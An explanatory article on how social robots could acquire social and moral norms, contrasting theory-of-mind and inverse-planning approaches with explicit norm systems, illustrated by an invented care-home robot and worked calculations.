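# How robots could learn social and moral norms, and why a theory of mind may not be enough

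## What a norm is and what a theory of mind is

Social robots are built to work among people, in places such as homes, hospitals and schools, and they have to do their tasks in ways those people will accept. This requires some ability to understand what people believe and want, which psychologists call a theory of mind. It also requires some understanding of the community's norms, meaning what the community expects, allows and forbids. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, argued in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that a robot among people needs both. He added that roboticists had worked on theory of mind for some time but had only more recently asked how a robot could acquire norms.

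An invented example helps to distinguish the two. An assistant robot that can move about, carry things, listen and speak starts work in a care home for older people. Some of the home's rules are posted on notices: visitors must sign in, only staff may enter the medicine room, and everyone must wash their hands before serving food. Other rules are unwritten. Carers knock before they enter a bedroom, even when the door is open. One resident, Ruth, always has the armchair by the window, and the others leave it empty while she is out. Staff do not discuss a resident's illness in front of other residents. In the lounge, a dozen people with different tastes share one television and have an understanding about who chooses the channel. A new human carer would arrive knowing a good part of this and would pick up most of it within weeks, but the robot starts with only what its makers have given it.

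### What makes something a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action A in a context C, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and demand this of one another. They call the first condition "prevalence" and the second "normative demand". Actions here include mental acts, omissions and bringing about an outcome, as well as visible movements.

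Knocking on bedroom doors meets both conditions. Carers do it, and colleagues or the resident would object if a carer walked in without knocking.

People demand that others follow a norm, and this normative demand separates it from a widespread preference. Many coffee drinkers add milk, but nobody insists that others do the same, so Malle and colleagues class the practice as a preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people expect it of each other. Shared habits also lack this demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does whether or not they expect others to do it. Goals guide action too, but they don't depend on demands from others. A carer who means to finish the breakfast round by nine has a goal even if nobody else holds her to it.

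Values are also broader than norms. Fairness, freedom and dignity bear on a large class of actions across many settings, whereas a norm covers what to do in a particular setting. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, describe a hierarchy that runs from concrete rules ("don't eat with your fingers") through middle-level principles ("be polite to the elderly") to abstract values such as respect. The lower levels put the higher ones into practice. In the care home, the principle that a bedroom is private puts dignity into practice, and knocking on the door puts that principle into practice. A robot told only to "respect the residents' dignity" would still have to learn that it should knock.

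A norm also differs from a physical barrier. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, point out that a norm has force only if a person could act otherwise. The lock on the medicine room prevents entry, while the notice beside it makes entry wrong but leaves it possible.

Two parts of the definition are open to dispute. One is that it omits sanctions, the responses that punish a violation, from a frown to exclusion. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the sociologist James Coleman both included sanctions in their accounts of what a norm is. Malle and colleagues leave them out, arguing that a community might have a norm that nobody has ever needed to enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms supports their view by noting that people often follow a norm when they are anonymous and almost certain not to be caught. The argument seems sound as a point about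 definition, but sanctions may still be the best evidence of a norm that a newcomer can get.

The accounts also disagree about how many people must follow a norm for it to exist. Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, whose 2013 account the same entry sets out, require only that a significant proportion of a group hold attitudes in favour of a principle and that a significant proportion know this. Nobody has to act on the principle. Suppose that all the carers think they should wash their hands before serving food, and all know that the others think so, but half of them skip it on busy days. On Brennan and colleagues' account, the norm still exists. On Malle and colleagues' account, that depends on whether half is "a sufficient number", for which they give no figure. They do allow that when norms change, strong demand for a behaviour can outlast the behaviour itself. Behaviour alone is a poor guide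 to whether a norm exists. Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. An observer would have seen no sharing, even though the norm of sharing was the reason they hunted alone.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines both conditions in terms of people's beliefs. On her account, people follow a social norm because they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). They prefer to conform only if they hold those beliefs. If a large band of thieves settled in an honest town, people would in time stop expecting honesty and lose their reason to be honest. For a robot in a care home, this means that the norms can lapse or change even if the notices on the wall stay the same.

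Malle and colleagues also distinguish between a community having a norm and an individual having or obeying it. To have a norm representation, an agent must know that people follow the instruction and demand it. To comply with the norm, the agent must also try to follow the instruction because people follow and demand it. If an engineer limits the robot's motor so that it always moves slowly past frail residents, the robot's behaviour fits a norm, but it is not complying with one in this sense. Researchers disagree about whether that matters as long as the robot doesn't knock anyone over.

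### Prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions

Norms come in at least three kinds. A prescription states what one must do (wash your hands before serving food), a prohibition states what one must not do (discuss a resident's illness in front of others), and a permission states what one may do (sit anywhere in the lounge except Ruth's chair). Prescriptions and prohibitions also vary in strength. Malle and colleagues note that in English, prescribed actions range from "suggested" to "required", and prohibited ones from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Taking Ruth's medication is forbidden, for example, while taking her chair is closer to frowned upon.

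The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) distinguishes norms that apply to everyone from those that apply only to people in certain positions. For example, a nurse is allowed to enter the medicine room, but a visitor is not. The robot is neither staff nor visitor, and on its first day the people in the home may not have decided which of their rules apply to it.

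### Social and moral norms

People commonly distinguish moral norms, such as the one against hitting, from social or conventional ones, such as those about dress. In the 1970s, the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel turned this distinction into an experimental test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes. The experimenter tells a participant, often a young child, about a transgression and asks whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another place or at another time. If the participant answers yes throughout, the experimenter counts the judgment as moral. If the participant says the wrongness depends on the authority and the place, the experimenter counts it as conventional. Participants also explain their answers, and Turiel expected them to mention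 harm, injustice or the violation of rights when explaining moral judgments.

The early results were very consistent. Most children distinguished moral rules from conventional ones by their fourth birthday, treating one child's hitting another quite differently from wearing pyjamas to school. The same test works in a care home, where a manager could make pyjamas acceptable at dinner by announcing it but could not make it acceptable to shove a resident. This difference matters for a robot that takes orders because it affects which rules a supervisor can waive.

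Problems arose when researchers studied cases beyond the schoolyard. In 1987 Richard Shweder and colleagues presented a range of cases to orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar and to Americans in Chicago. The Indian participants judged it a serious wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, and their answers fitted the moral pattern, although nobody appeared to be harmed. Turiel and colleagues replied that the participants did see harm, because they believed the son's meal would deprive his father's soul of salvation. If so, the two groups share a conception of morality but disagree about the facts.

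Jonathan Haidt and colleagues tested this directly in a 1993 study. They described disgusting or disrespectful acts, such as a family eating its own dog after a car had killed it, and asked participants in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities whether anyone was hurt. Participants in Recife, the poorer and less westernised of the Brazilian cities, were more likely than those in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral violations, but social class made a much larger difference than city did. However, Haidt's team asked about punishment, which Turiel's group rejects as a sign that a judgment is moral, and left out the question about authority. Two more recent studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues corrected both problems, and participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts that they themselves called harmless. These two studies are better evidence against defining morality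 by harm, though two is a small number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the cross-cultural question as undecided.

Some philosophers would give up the distinction between moral and conventional norms. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris reviews work that has led many to conclude that moral judgment is not a distinctive kind of judgment. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* is more cautious. It uses one notion of norm to cover harm, fairness and queueing at the grocery store, and leaves it to research whether moral thinking is a distinct type. The definition by Malle and colleagues is compatible with that approach because neither of its two conditions refers to the content of the norm. A robot's designers can therefore record whether a rule lapses when the manager says so, or when the setting changes, without first deciding whether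 the rule is a moral one.

### Theory of mind

Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, describes theory of mind as the everyday ability to understand how beliefs, desires and intentions shape what people do. The standard test concerns false belief. A child watches Jill put a toy in a drawer and leave. Someone moves the toy to a cupboard while Jill is away, and the child is asked where Jill will look when she comes back. Younger children consistently say the cupboard, where the toy is. Older children, typically from some point in the preschool years, say the drawer, where Jill thinks it is. They understand that people act on their beliefs, even when those beliefs are mistaken.

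Such cases come up every day in the care home. A carer moves Ruth's glasses from the bedside table to a drawer while Ruth is asleep. A robot that tracks only where the glasses are will expect her to open the drawer, but one with a theory of mind will expect her to look for them on the table and can tell her where they are before she gets upset.

A theory of mind covers more than understanding false beliefs. Wellman also lists understanding that people can want different things, hold different beliefs about the same situation, not know something, and feel one emotion while showing another. The last of these is the hardest for children in North America and Europe. It may also be hard for a robot, for example when a resident is upset but says she is all right.

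### What each capacity supplies

On the robot's first afternoon in the lounge, Ruth looks at the clock, frowns at the cookery programme on the television and reaches for a remote control that is too far away. Theory of mind lets the robot work out that she wants a different channel, and perhaps that she thinks the news is on at four when it is on at five today. But the robot still doesn't know whether it may change the channel. Two other residents are watching. In this home, whoever sat down first chooses the channel until the programme ends, and staff ask before they touch the remote. A robot that knew these rules but had no theory of mind would leave the television alone without noticing that Ruth wanted anything.

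There is a fair case that a robot could derive what it may do from what people believe and want, rather than having to acquire norms separately. The other two residents want to see the end of their programme, and a robot that inferred this would have a reason to leave the channel as it is. More generally, demands and expectations are states of mind, so a robot that was good enough at inferring states of mind might be able to infer the norms from them.

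A norm need not match what the individuals concerned would prefer. Robyn Dawes reported in 1972 that every landlord in a set of interviews was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but that they thought only half of other landlords would. Anyone who learned only the landlords' own preferences would have missed what they believed the general practice to be. The norm might still be derived from mental states, since a belief about other landlords is one, but a robot would have to infer more than each person's wishes. Inferences about mental states may also depend on norms. Schmidt and Rakoczy cite research in which people's view of whether an act was right or wrong affected how they interpreted the intention behind it.

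Researchers have proposed several ways for robots to learn norms. A robot might infer them from people's minds, for instance by inverse planning, which means working back from people's actions to the goals and beliefs that would make those actions sensible. Its designers might give it an explicit system of norms that it adds to as it learns. It might also learn what its community enforces, or use a large model pretrained on text and images that describe human conduct.

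### State, action, reward and policy

Much of this work borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on what it does. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment. For example, the cookery programme is on, three residents are in the lounge, and Ruth is reaching for the remote. An action, a, is something the agent can do in that state, such as changing the channel, asking the others or waiting. The reward, R(s, a), is a number that scores the action in that state. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives either an action or a probability for each possible action in every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight.

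If the robot's reward is only Ruth's satisfaction, the best policy may be to change the channel at once. The designers can write a norm into the reward, as a penalty for touching the remote without asking, or they can remove that action from the robot's options whenever others are watching TV. The robot may also learn to ask first because asking earned more reward, without storing a statement of the norm in its memory.

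## The view that a robot should model people's minds and infer what they want

A robot that serves only Ruth's wishes will change the channel and annoy the two other residents. One remedy is to build a robot that serves everyone in the room and is good at working out what they want. On this view, a robot with a good theory of mind will behave well. Carers knock because residents value their privacy, and people leave the armchair empty because Ruth would be upset if someone else sat in it. A robot that understood these wants would have the same reasons to knock and to leave the chair empty.

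This view has much in its favour. Many of the home's rules protect things people want, so a robot that keeps track of those wants can handle situations the rules don't cover. No notice covers what to do if Ruth falls behind a closed bedroom door, but anyone who understands why carers knock will see why they shouldn't wait for an answer this time. Nobody has to write the rules down, and the robot can adapt when people change their minds. The view also has a worked-out mathematical basis, which the rival views mostly lack.

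### Early history

In *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, an early attempt to give a robot a theory of mind, Scassellati (2002) took two psychologists' accounts of how children come to understand other minds and asked what a robot would need to develop the same way. In Alan Leslie's account, children use separate mental systems to explain events by mechanics, by the goals of agents and by their beliefs, and the system for beliefs develops last. Simon Baron-Cohen's account starts from two cues, things that move by themselves and things that look like eyes. A child infers goals from self-propelled movement ("she wants to go over there") and infers what someone sees from their eyes. Sharing attention with an adult comes next, and an understanding of beliefs develops between about 18 months and four years.

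Scassellati worked with Cog, a robot at MIT with a torso, two arms and a head with four cameras. A 2000 version of the paper reported that Cog could find faces and eyes under a variety of conditions. Scassellati was still building the system for distinguishing living things from objects by their motion, and he had not yet made Cog follow a person's gaze. Cog was far from being able to attribute beliefs to anyone. A robot in a care home depends on the same basic skills, because it has to detect a glance before it can infer anything from it.

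### Inverse planning, step by step

By the end of that decade, cognitive scientists at MIT had a precise account of the inference itself. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assume that people tend to take efficient routes to their goals. An observer can therefore work back from the movements to the goal with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

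The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person acted. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of the actions if the person had that goal. Their product is proportional to the posterior, the probability of the goal given the actions. To make the probabilities add up to one, the observer divides each product by the sum of the products for all the goals.

Suppose the robot sees Ruth leave her bedroom after lunch and assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to each of two goals, her armchair and the tea trolley. At the end of the corridor she turns left, which is the shorter way to the armchair and the longer way to the trolley. The robot's model gives a probability of 0.8 that she would turn left if she wanted the armchair, and 0.3 if she wanted the trolley. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.40 for the armchair and 0.15 for the trolley. Dividing 0.40 by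 their sum, 0.55, gives a probability of about 0.73 that she wants the armchair.

A second turn with the same likelihoods would raise the chair's probability to 0.88. The prior matters just as much. If Ruth had gone for tea on nine afternoons out of ten, the chair's probability after the first left turn would be only 0.23.

The likelihoods come from a model of how people choose. Baker and colleagues assume that people pick better actions more often, but not always the best one. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where longer routes have lower value and β sets how consistently the person chooses well. If each extra step lowers the value by one and β is 0.7, a person choosing between two routes that differ by two steps will take the shorter one about 80% of the time. With β near zero, the person is about equally likely to take either route, and with a large β, they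 almost never take the longer one. Allowing for error in this way stops a single odd step from ruling out a goal.

To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap that gave the dot a short cut to goal B. When the dot went around the wall instead, participants treated the detour as evidence of what it wanted. They rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest moves fitted both goals equally well.

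A model in which the goal could change along the way correlated 0.97 with the participants' ratings, against 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. But a much simpler rule, which takes the goal to be whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96. In a second experiment, another 16 participants saw the whole path and judged what the dot had been aiming for earlier. Inverse planning correlated 0.95 with their judgments, and the simple rule 0.91. The advantage of inverse planning therefore comes mostly from a small number of cases like the one with the gap. Those cases matter for learning norms because people who comply with a norm often take a detour too.

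The 2009 model assumed that the person knows everything about the surroundings, so it couldn't represent a false belief. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, removed that assumption. In their main example, a student leaves his office to get lunch from one of three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese or Mexican), at most two of which can park on campus on any day. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner of a building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Although the Mexican truck never appeared, participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly thought the Mexican truck was around the corner, and the model gave the same answer.

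For a single action, the calculation multiplies four terms:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percepts, old belief) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

From right to left, the observer starts with a guess about the situation and about what the student believes and wants. It works out what he can see from where he stands, how that would change his belief, and how likely he would be to act as he did, given the new belief and those desires. It ranks highest the combinations of situation, belief and desire that make his walk most probable. In the same way, a robot that saw Ruth pat the empty bedside table could infer that she wants her glasses and believes they are still there.

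*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to social goals. Its model infers whether one agent is helping or hindering another who is trying, for example, to get up a hill or open a box. A robot in a lounge needs to make similar inferences, because what one resident wants often concerns another resident.

### Learning to model minds from behaviour

In these models, researchers write down in advance how people plan. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) instead describes a DeepMind neural network, ToMnet, that learns this from examples. It has three parts. One summarises an agent's character from its behaviour in earlier episodes, another summarises its current state of mind from its behaviour so far in the present episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict its next action. The agents were programs, each with a favourite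 object, that moved around small grid mazes.

The team then built a version of the false-belief test. An agent saw its favourite object but had to walk away and reach another square before it could come back. Sometimes the objects swapped places while out of its sight. ToMnet had access to the whole maze, including the swap, and correctly predicted that the agent would head back to where the object had been. None of these agents had appeared in its training data. Its predictions followed much the same pattern even when that data had contained no swaps.

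ToMnet was less exact about what an agent could see, and it overestimated how much distant changes would affect an agent's behaviour. The team also trained a version to output the agents' beliefs directly, but the training required agents that reported their beliefs at every step. Rabinowitz and colleagues expect that this method won't scale in its current form, because people reveal much less of what they believe.

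Researchers also dispute whether such networks represent mental states at all. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) tested a variant called ToMnet-N, which predicted movements accurately. The paper attributes this mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which were false-belief scenarios. That explanation fits the variant better than the original network, which did well without any swaps in its training data. The dispute matters for robots because a network that only matches familiar patterns is likely to fail when a resident does something unusual. Researchers continue to build on the design. *ToMCAT* (2025), for instance, trains such a network to predict what different teammates will do.

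There is much less evidence from physical robots. *ToP-ToM* (2023), a paper on robots that take people's trust into account, describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a robot observer predicted the behaviour of a robot actor. The observer predicted better when the two robots had different views of the scene than when they had the same view, and *ToP-ToM* treats this as a sign of some theory of mind. But Chen's team had one robot predict another, ToMnet predicted programs, and Baker's participants watched dots and triangles. These experiments measured prediction, so they don't show how much better a robot with a theory of mind would serve a person.

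### Language models on theory-of-mind tests

A robot's designers could also leave the inference to a language model, by describing the scene in words and asking what Ruth believes. Psychologists have given such models many of the tests they give to children. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that Michal Kosinski found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old. But the text these models learn from may include the classic tests and their answers. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski dealt with this problem by using forty new tasks, written by a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. GPT-4, a newer model, solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do. The newer model matched younger children, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice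 of tasks.

Small changes to a task have also caused failures. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Tomer Ullman, who had earlier worked on *Help or Hinder*, made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn and had no reason to believe the label. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3.5 passed many original stories of this type but failed the altered versions. A robot with the same weakness might tell Ruth where her glasses are while she is looking at them.

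*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* also covers a study in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 did better than children aged seven to ten on ordinary false-belief tasks. The models were less accurate on second-order tasks, which ask what one person thinks that another person thinks. This kind of reasoning matters for norms, since on Bicchieri's account people follow a norm partly because of what they believe others expect of them. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports similarly uneven results on BigToM, a large set of generated stories, where GPT-4 showed human-like patterns on many tasks but was inconsistent.

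All these results concern models from 2022 and 2023, so they are a poor guide to what a robot built on a 2026 model could infer. But they do show why a high score on familiar stories is weak evidence, and the survey repeats a call for tests that can't have appeared in a model's training data. Researchers have continued to produce new tests. *OmniToM* (2026) examines models' explicit representations of belief, and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compares 41 models with public weights. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) is closer to a robot's situation, because it examines whether a model can plan and act to make someone else believe something.

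### Inverse reinforcement learning

Besides knowing what Ruth wants this afternoon, the robot needs to know how much the people in the home care about different things, such as comfort, privacy and getting breakfast on time. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer this from their behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem in 2000 as finding the reward function that someone's behaviour optimises, given measurements of that behaviour over time. In a common version, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designers choose, and the algorithm estimates the weights.

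Suppose a carer spends five seconds knocking at every door. If her reward depends only on time and the resident's privacy, and each second subtracts one unit, then knocking makes sense only if entering unannounced would subtract at least five. A robot that watches her can infer this minimum, but it can't tell whether the penalty is six or sixty, because she would knock in either case. Usually, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some researchers add a rule for choosing among them, while others start from a prior over reward functions and assume, as in inverse planning, that people choose better actions more often.

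In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to give a robot its objective. The first is that the robot would adopt the human's reward as its own. If it learned from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, it would want coffee for itself, which nobody wants it to do. The second is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they can, as though nobody were watching. Someone who makes her coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

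### Assistance games

Their solution, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game between a human and a robot that later work often calls an assistance game. The human knows the reward function, represented by a parameter θ. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over possible values of θ. Both players receive the human's reward, so the robot does well only by giving her what she wants. It therefore has an incentive to learn what she wants, and she has an incentive to teach it.

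An example with office supplies shows how this changes the human's behaviour. She makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would infer a stronger preference from two staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

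Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. When the simulated human chose demonstrations to teach the robot, the robot estimated the reward better, and earned more of it, than when the human simply did the task well. In a further test, the robot did best when it expected the human to be fairly but not perfectly rational. Real people may be less predictable teachers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says that it isn't feasible to program both players with an agreed strategy. This is a problem because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, what an action reveals about θ depends on the human's whole policy. If Ruth reaches for the remote only as a last resort, that action reveals more about what she wants than it would from someone who fidgets with the remote all day.

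A robot in a care home also serves many people. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that acts for several humans whose payoffs may differ widely. They note that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, and that people may act strategically. A resident who knows that the robot adds up everyone's wishes has a reason to exaggerate a mild preference for the cookery programme. The researchers examined a game in which people first reveal their preferences by choosing options for themselves, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. People are less tempted to mislead the robot in this game because they would have to choose an option they like less.

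### Norms as part of what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' framework suggests a way for a robot to follow norms without storing any, though they don't discuss norms themselves. When a behaviour displeases people, it lowers their reward. A robot that infers their reward will learn this along with everything else they care about, and will avoid the behaviour for the same reason that it fetches the tea. On this argument, a separate store of norms would only duplicate information already in the reward.

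Suppose, using invented numbers, that watching the news in the lounge is worth 3 to Ruth, and that the two other residents would each lose 2 if the robot changed the channel without asking. Changing it scores 3 − 4 = −1, while leaving the television alone scores 0. Asking first subtracts 0.5 for the interruption. If there is an even chance that the others will agree, and they don't mind the change once they have, asking has an expected score of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1. The robot therefore asks first, as the staff do, although it has no record in its memory that staff ask before they touch the remote.

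The robot would also know when to make an exception. If the other two residents went to bed, the loss would disappear and it could put the news on at once. A norm would be stronger when breaking it caused a larger loss, so taking Ruth's medication would score far worse than taking her chair. The robot could learn these losses from frowns and complaints, and from detours like those in the maze experiment. A carer who stops to knock at an open door is acting inefficiently if all she wants is to deliver breakfast. Using inverse planning, the robot would favour the explanation that walking straight in causes a loss.

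Critics object that an inferred reward can't by itself separate a norm from a preference, and whether following norms requires mindreading at all is a separate question. Even a robot that inferred everyone's wants perfectly could break a norm by trying to maximise their total satisfaction. Suppose three residents are curious about Ruth's illness. Hearing about it would be worth 1 to each of them, and Ruth would lose 2 if the robot told them. Telling them would produce a net gain of 1, but the home's norm forbids it. The designers could make the robot keep quiet by giving Ruth's privacy more weight than the others' curiosity. However, they would have to decide which wants deserve extra weight, and would therefore be putting the home's norm into the reward by hand.

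## The view that a robot needs an explicit system of norms

If designers have to put a norm such as confidentiality into the reward by hand, they could instead store it explicitly as a norm. The robot would keep a record that staff don't discuss a resident's illness in front of others, and it would check that record before speaking. On this view, a robot needs many such records, along with ways to learn them, find the ones that apply and act on them.

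Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) set out the main version of this proposal in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, published as a book chapter in 2017. They ask what gives people a capacity for norms and how engineers might build it into a robot. In their account, people learn norms flexibly, even though all norms share a general logical format. They also say that people store norms in an organised way, activate them according to context and update them continuously. The American defence research agency DARPA (2017) helped to fund the work. DARPA official Reza Ghanadan said that a robot would need to learn, represent, activate and apply a large number of norms to become social, or perhaps even ethical.

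The proposal takes the human mind as its model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a central idea in the psychology of norms is that human minds contain a norm system, a set of mechanisms that handle information about norms and produce behaviour relevant to them. Heyes (2023) reports that a group of anthropologists, biologists, economists and others also believe that genetic evolution specialised these mechanisms for the task. A robot's designers needn't take a position on that, since they have to supply the mechanisms either way.

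### Six properties of human norms

In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues list six properties that a robot's norms should share with human ones. Norms come in several types, depend on context, vary in prevalence, vary in how strongly people demand them, can conflict, and form an organised structure. The differences in demand help to resolve conflicts. The type is the simplest property to record, and a robot needs it. A robot that has stored only "the armchair by the window" can't tell whether it should use the chair or leave it alone.

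The researchers asked people what one is supposed to do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the prescriptions people named applied to only one scene. The 2019 paper describes this as initial research and gives no details of the sample.

A later, fuller study, *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021), analysed answers from 119 online participants about pictures of eight public scenes, including a library, a beach and a restaurant. Each participant saw four scenes and had a minute per scene to type what people are supposed to do, allowed to do, or not allowed to do there. The researchers took the ten most common answers for each scene and counted how many were unique to that scene. The share was 87.5% for prescriptions (a little below the earlier figure), 82.5% for permissions, and only 48.8% for prohibitions.

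In a second experiment, other participants saw the same scenes and judged whether a norm applied to each of a series of actions. They accepted 95% of the prescriptions that people had named for that scene, but also about half of those named for other scenes. The first experiment therefore probably made norms look more specific to each scene than they are. The scenes also had little in common. A care home's lounge and dining room are much more alike than a cave and a boardroom, so a robot there could probably reuse more of its norms.

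The early data on prevalence are harder to interpret. The 2019 paper gives prevalence rates for the eight norms that people stated most often for a scene, from 94% for the first to 21% for the eighth. These rates appear to be the share of participants who named each norm, a measure that the 2021 study calls "community agreement". The share of people who follow a norm may be quite different. Every visitor to the care home might sign in, for example, while few would think to mention it. Malle and colleagues add that a robot usually couldn't estimate prevalence by observation alone. Its designer would have to supply a starting value, which the robot would then update by watching people and asking them.

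The evidence on graded demand is stronger. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020) used four studies to test whether English speakers agree on how strong different normative terms are. In the last study, 190 people each ranked eight terms for either prescriptions or prohibitions. They then rated each term from 1 to 11 for how strongly a community that uses it wants the action or tries to deter it. Participants agreed closely, and five terms on each side had clearly distinct strengths. For prescriptions these were "suggested", "encouraged", "called for", "expected" and "required", with average ratings from 5.4 to 10.3. For prohibitions they were "frowned upon", "objectionable", "unacceptable", "barred" and "forbidden", with averages from 4.3 to 10.6.

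Strong demand usually goes with high prevalence, but neither can replace the other. For example, many people may follow a weakly demanded norm because they benefit from it. As a first approximation, the 2019 paper treats demand as a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as the severity of a violation's consequences.

Graded demand also helps a robot choose when every available action would break some norm. It can look for the action with the least serious violations, where breaking a more strongly demanded norm counts as more serious.

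The sixth property, structure, is the least certain. Malle and colleagues suggest that norms form a network. Each node is an instruction with its own strength, and each link represents the probability that the same context will activate both norms. The more prevalent or important norms form a core, with weaker ones around it. The researchers expect dense clusters for particular contexts, joined by a few norms that belong to more than one cluster. In the 2021 study, people tended to name the more widely shared norms first, as one would expect if these formed a core, but the correlation was modest (0.26 in absolute value). There is no direct evidence yet for a network, according to the study's discussion.

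### From a conditional rule to a value between 0 and 1

Most formal work on norms uses deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. A deontic operator, 𝔻, marks an action as prescribed, prohibited or permitted. With C for the context and A for the action, a norm has the form:

C → 𝔻(A)

For example, if people are watching television in the lounge, then it is obligatory to ask them before touching the remote.

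The arrow causes problems because, in standard logic, "if C, then X" counts as true whenever C is false. So when the television is off, it would be true that if people are watching it, the robot must throw the remote out of the window. The arrow also works badly for duties that arise when someone has failed in another duty, such as the duty to apologise after walking in without knocking. Malle and colleagues refer to a 1963 paper by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm about such duties.

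The alternative is to drop the arrow and have the operator relate the action directly to the context:

𝔻(A, C)

This expression can take a value from 0 to 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 means permitted and 1 means prescribed. Values in between express weaker prohibitions and prescriptions. The 2019 paper describes a proposal to put a confidence interval around the value and to treat prevalence as the uncertainty that this interval expresses.

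The robot would combine the features it observes into an estimate of how likely it is to be in context C, so not every feature of C has to be present. For example, a lounge is still a lounge when its television is away for repair.

Here is a small set of norms for the care-home lounge. The values come from Malle's average ratings, using a simple conversion that is not his. A rating of 1 becomes 0.5, and a rating of 11 becomes 1 for a prescription or 0 for a prohibition. The intervals are invented.

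| Action in the lounge | Strength in words | Value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash hands before serving food | required | 0.97 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Answer a resident's question | expected | 0.89 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Ask those watching before touching the remote | called for | 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.95 |
| Switch on a lamp | permitted | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Use Ruth's armchair | frowned upon | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
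| Discuss a resident's illness in front of others | forbidden | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.05 |

In a network, the norms about the remote and the armchair would be strongly linked because the lounge usually activates both. The hand-washing norm would also be linked to norms for the dining room and kitchen, so it would connect the lounge's cluster to theirs.

### Whether one scale is enough

Whether a value on this scale falls above or below 0.5 gives the norm's type, and its distance from 0.5 gives the strength. The scale also handles omissions, since a value of 0.02 for discussing Ruth's illness corresponds to 0.98 for keeping quiet about it.

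Permission fits this scale less well. The robot is permitted to do anything it is required to do, yet hand-washing has a value of 0.97 and permission has a value of 0.5. The designers could fix this by counting every action above some threshold as permitted. Malle's 2020 studies somewhat support a continuous scale with permission in the middle. Participants took "permitted" to lean slightly towards encouragement and "tolerated" slightly towards discouragement.

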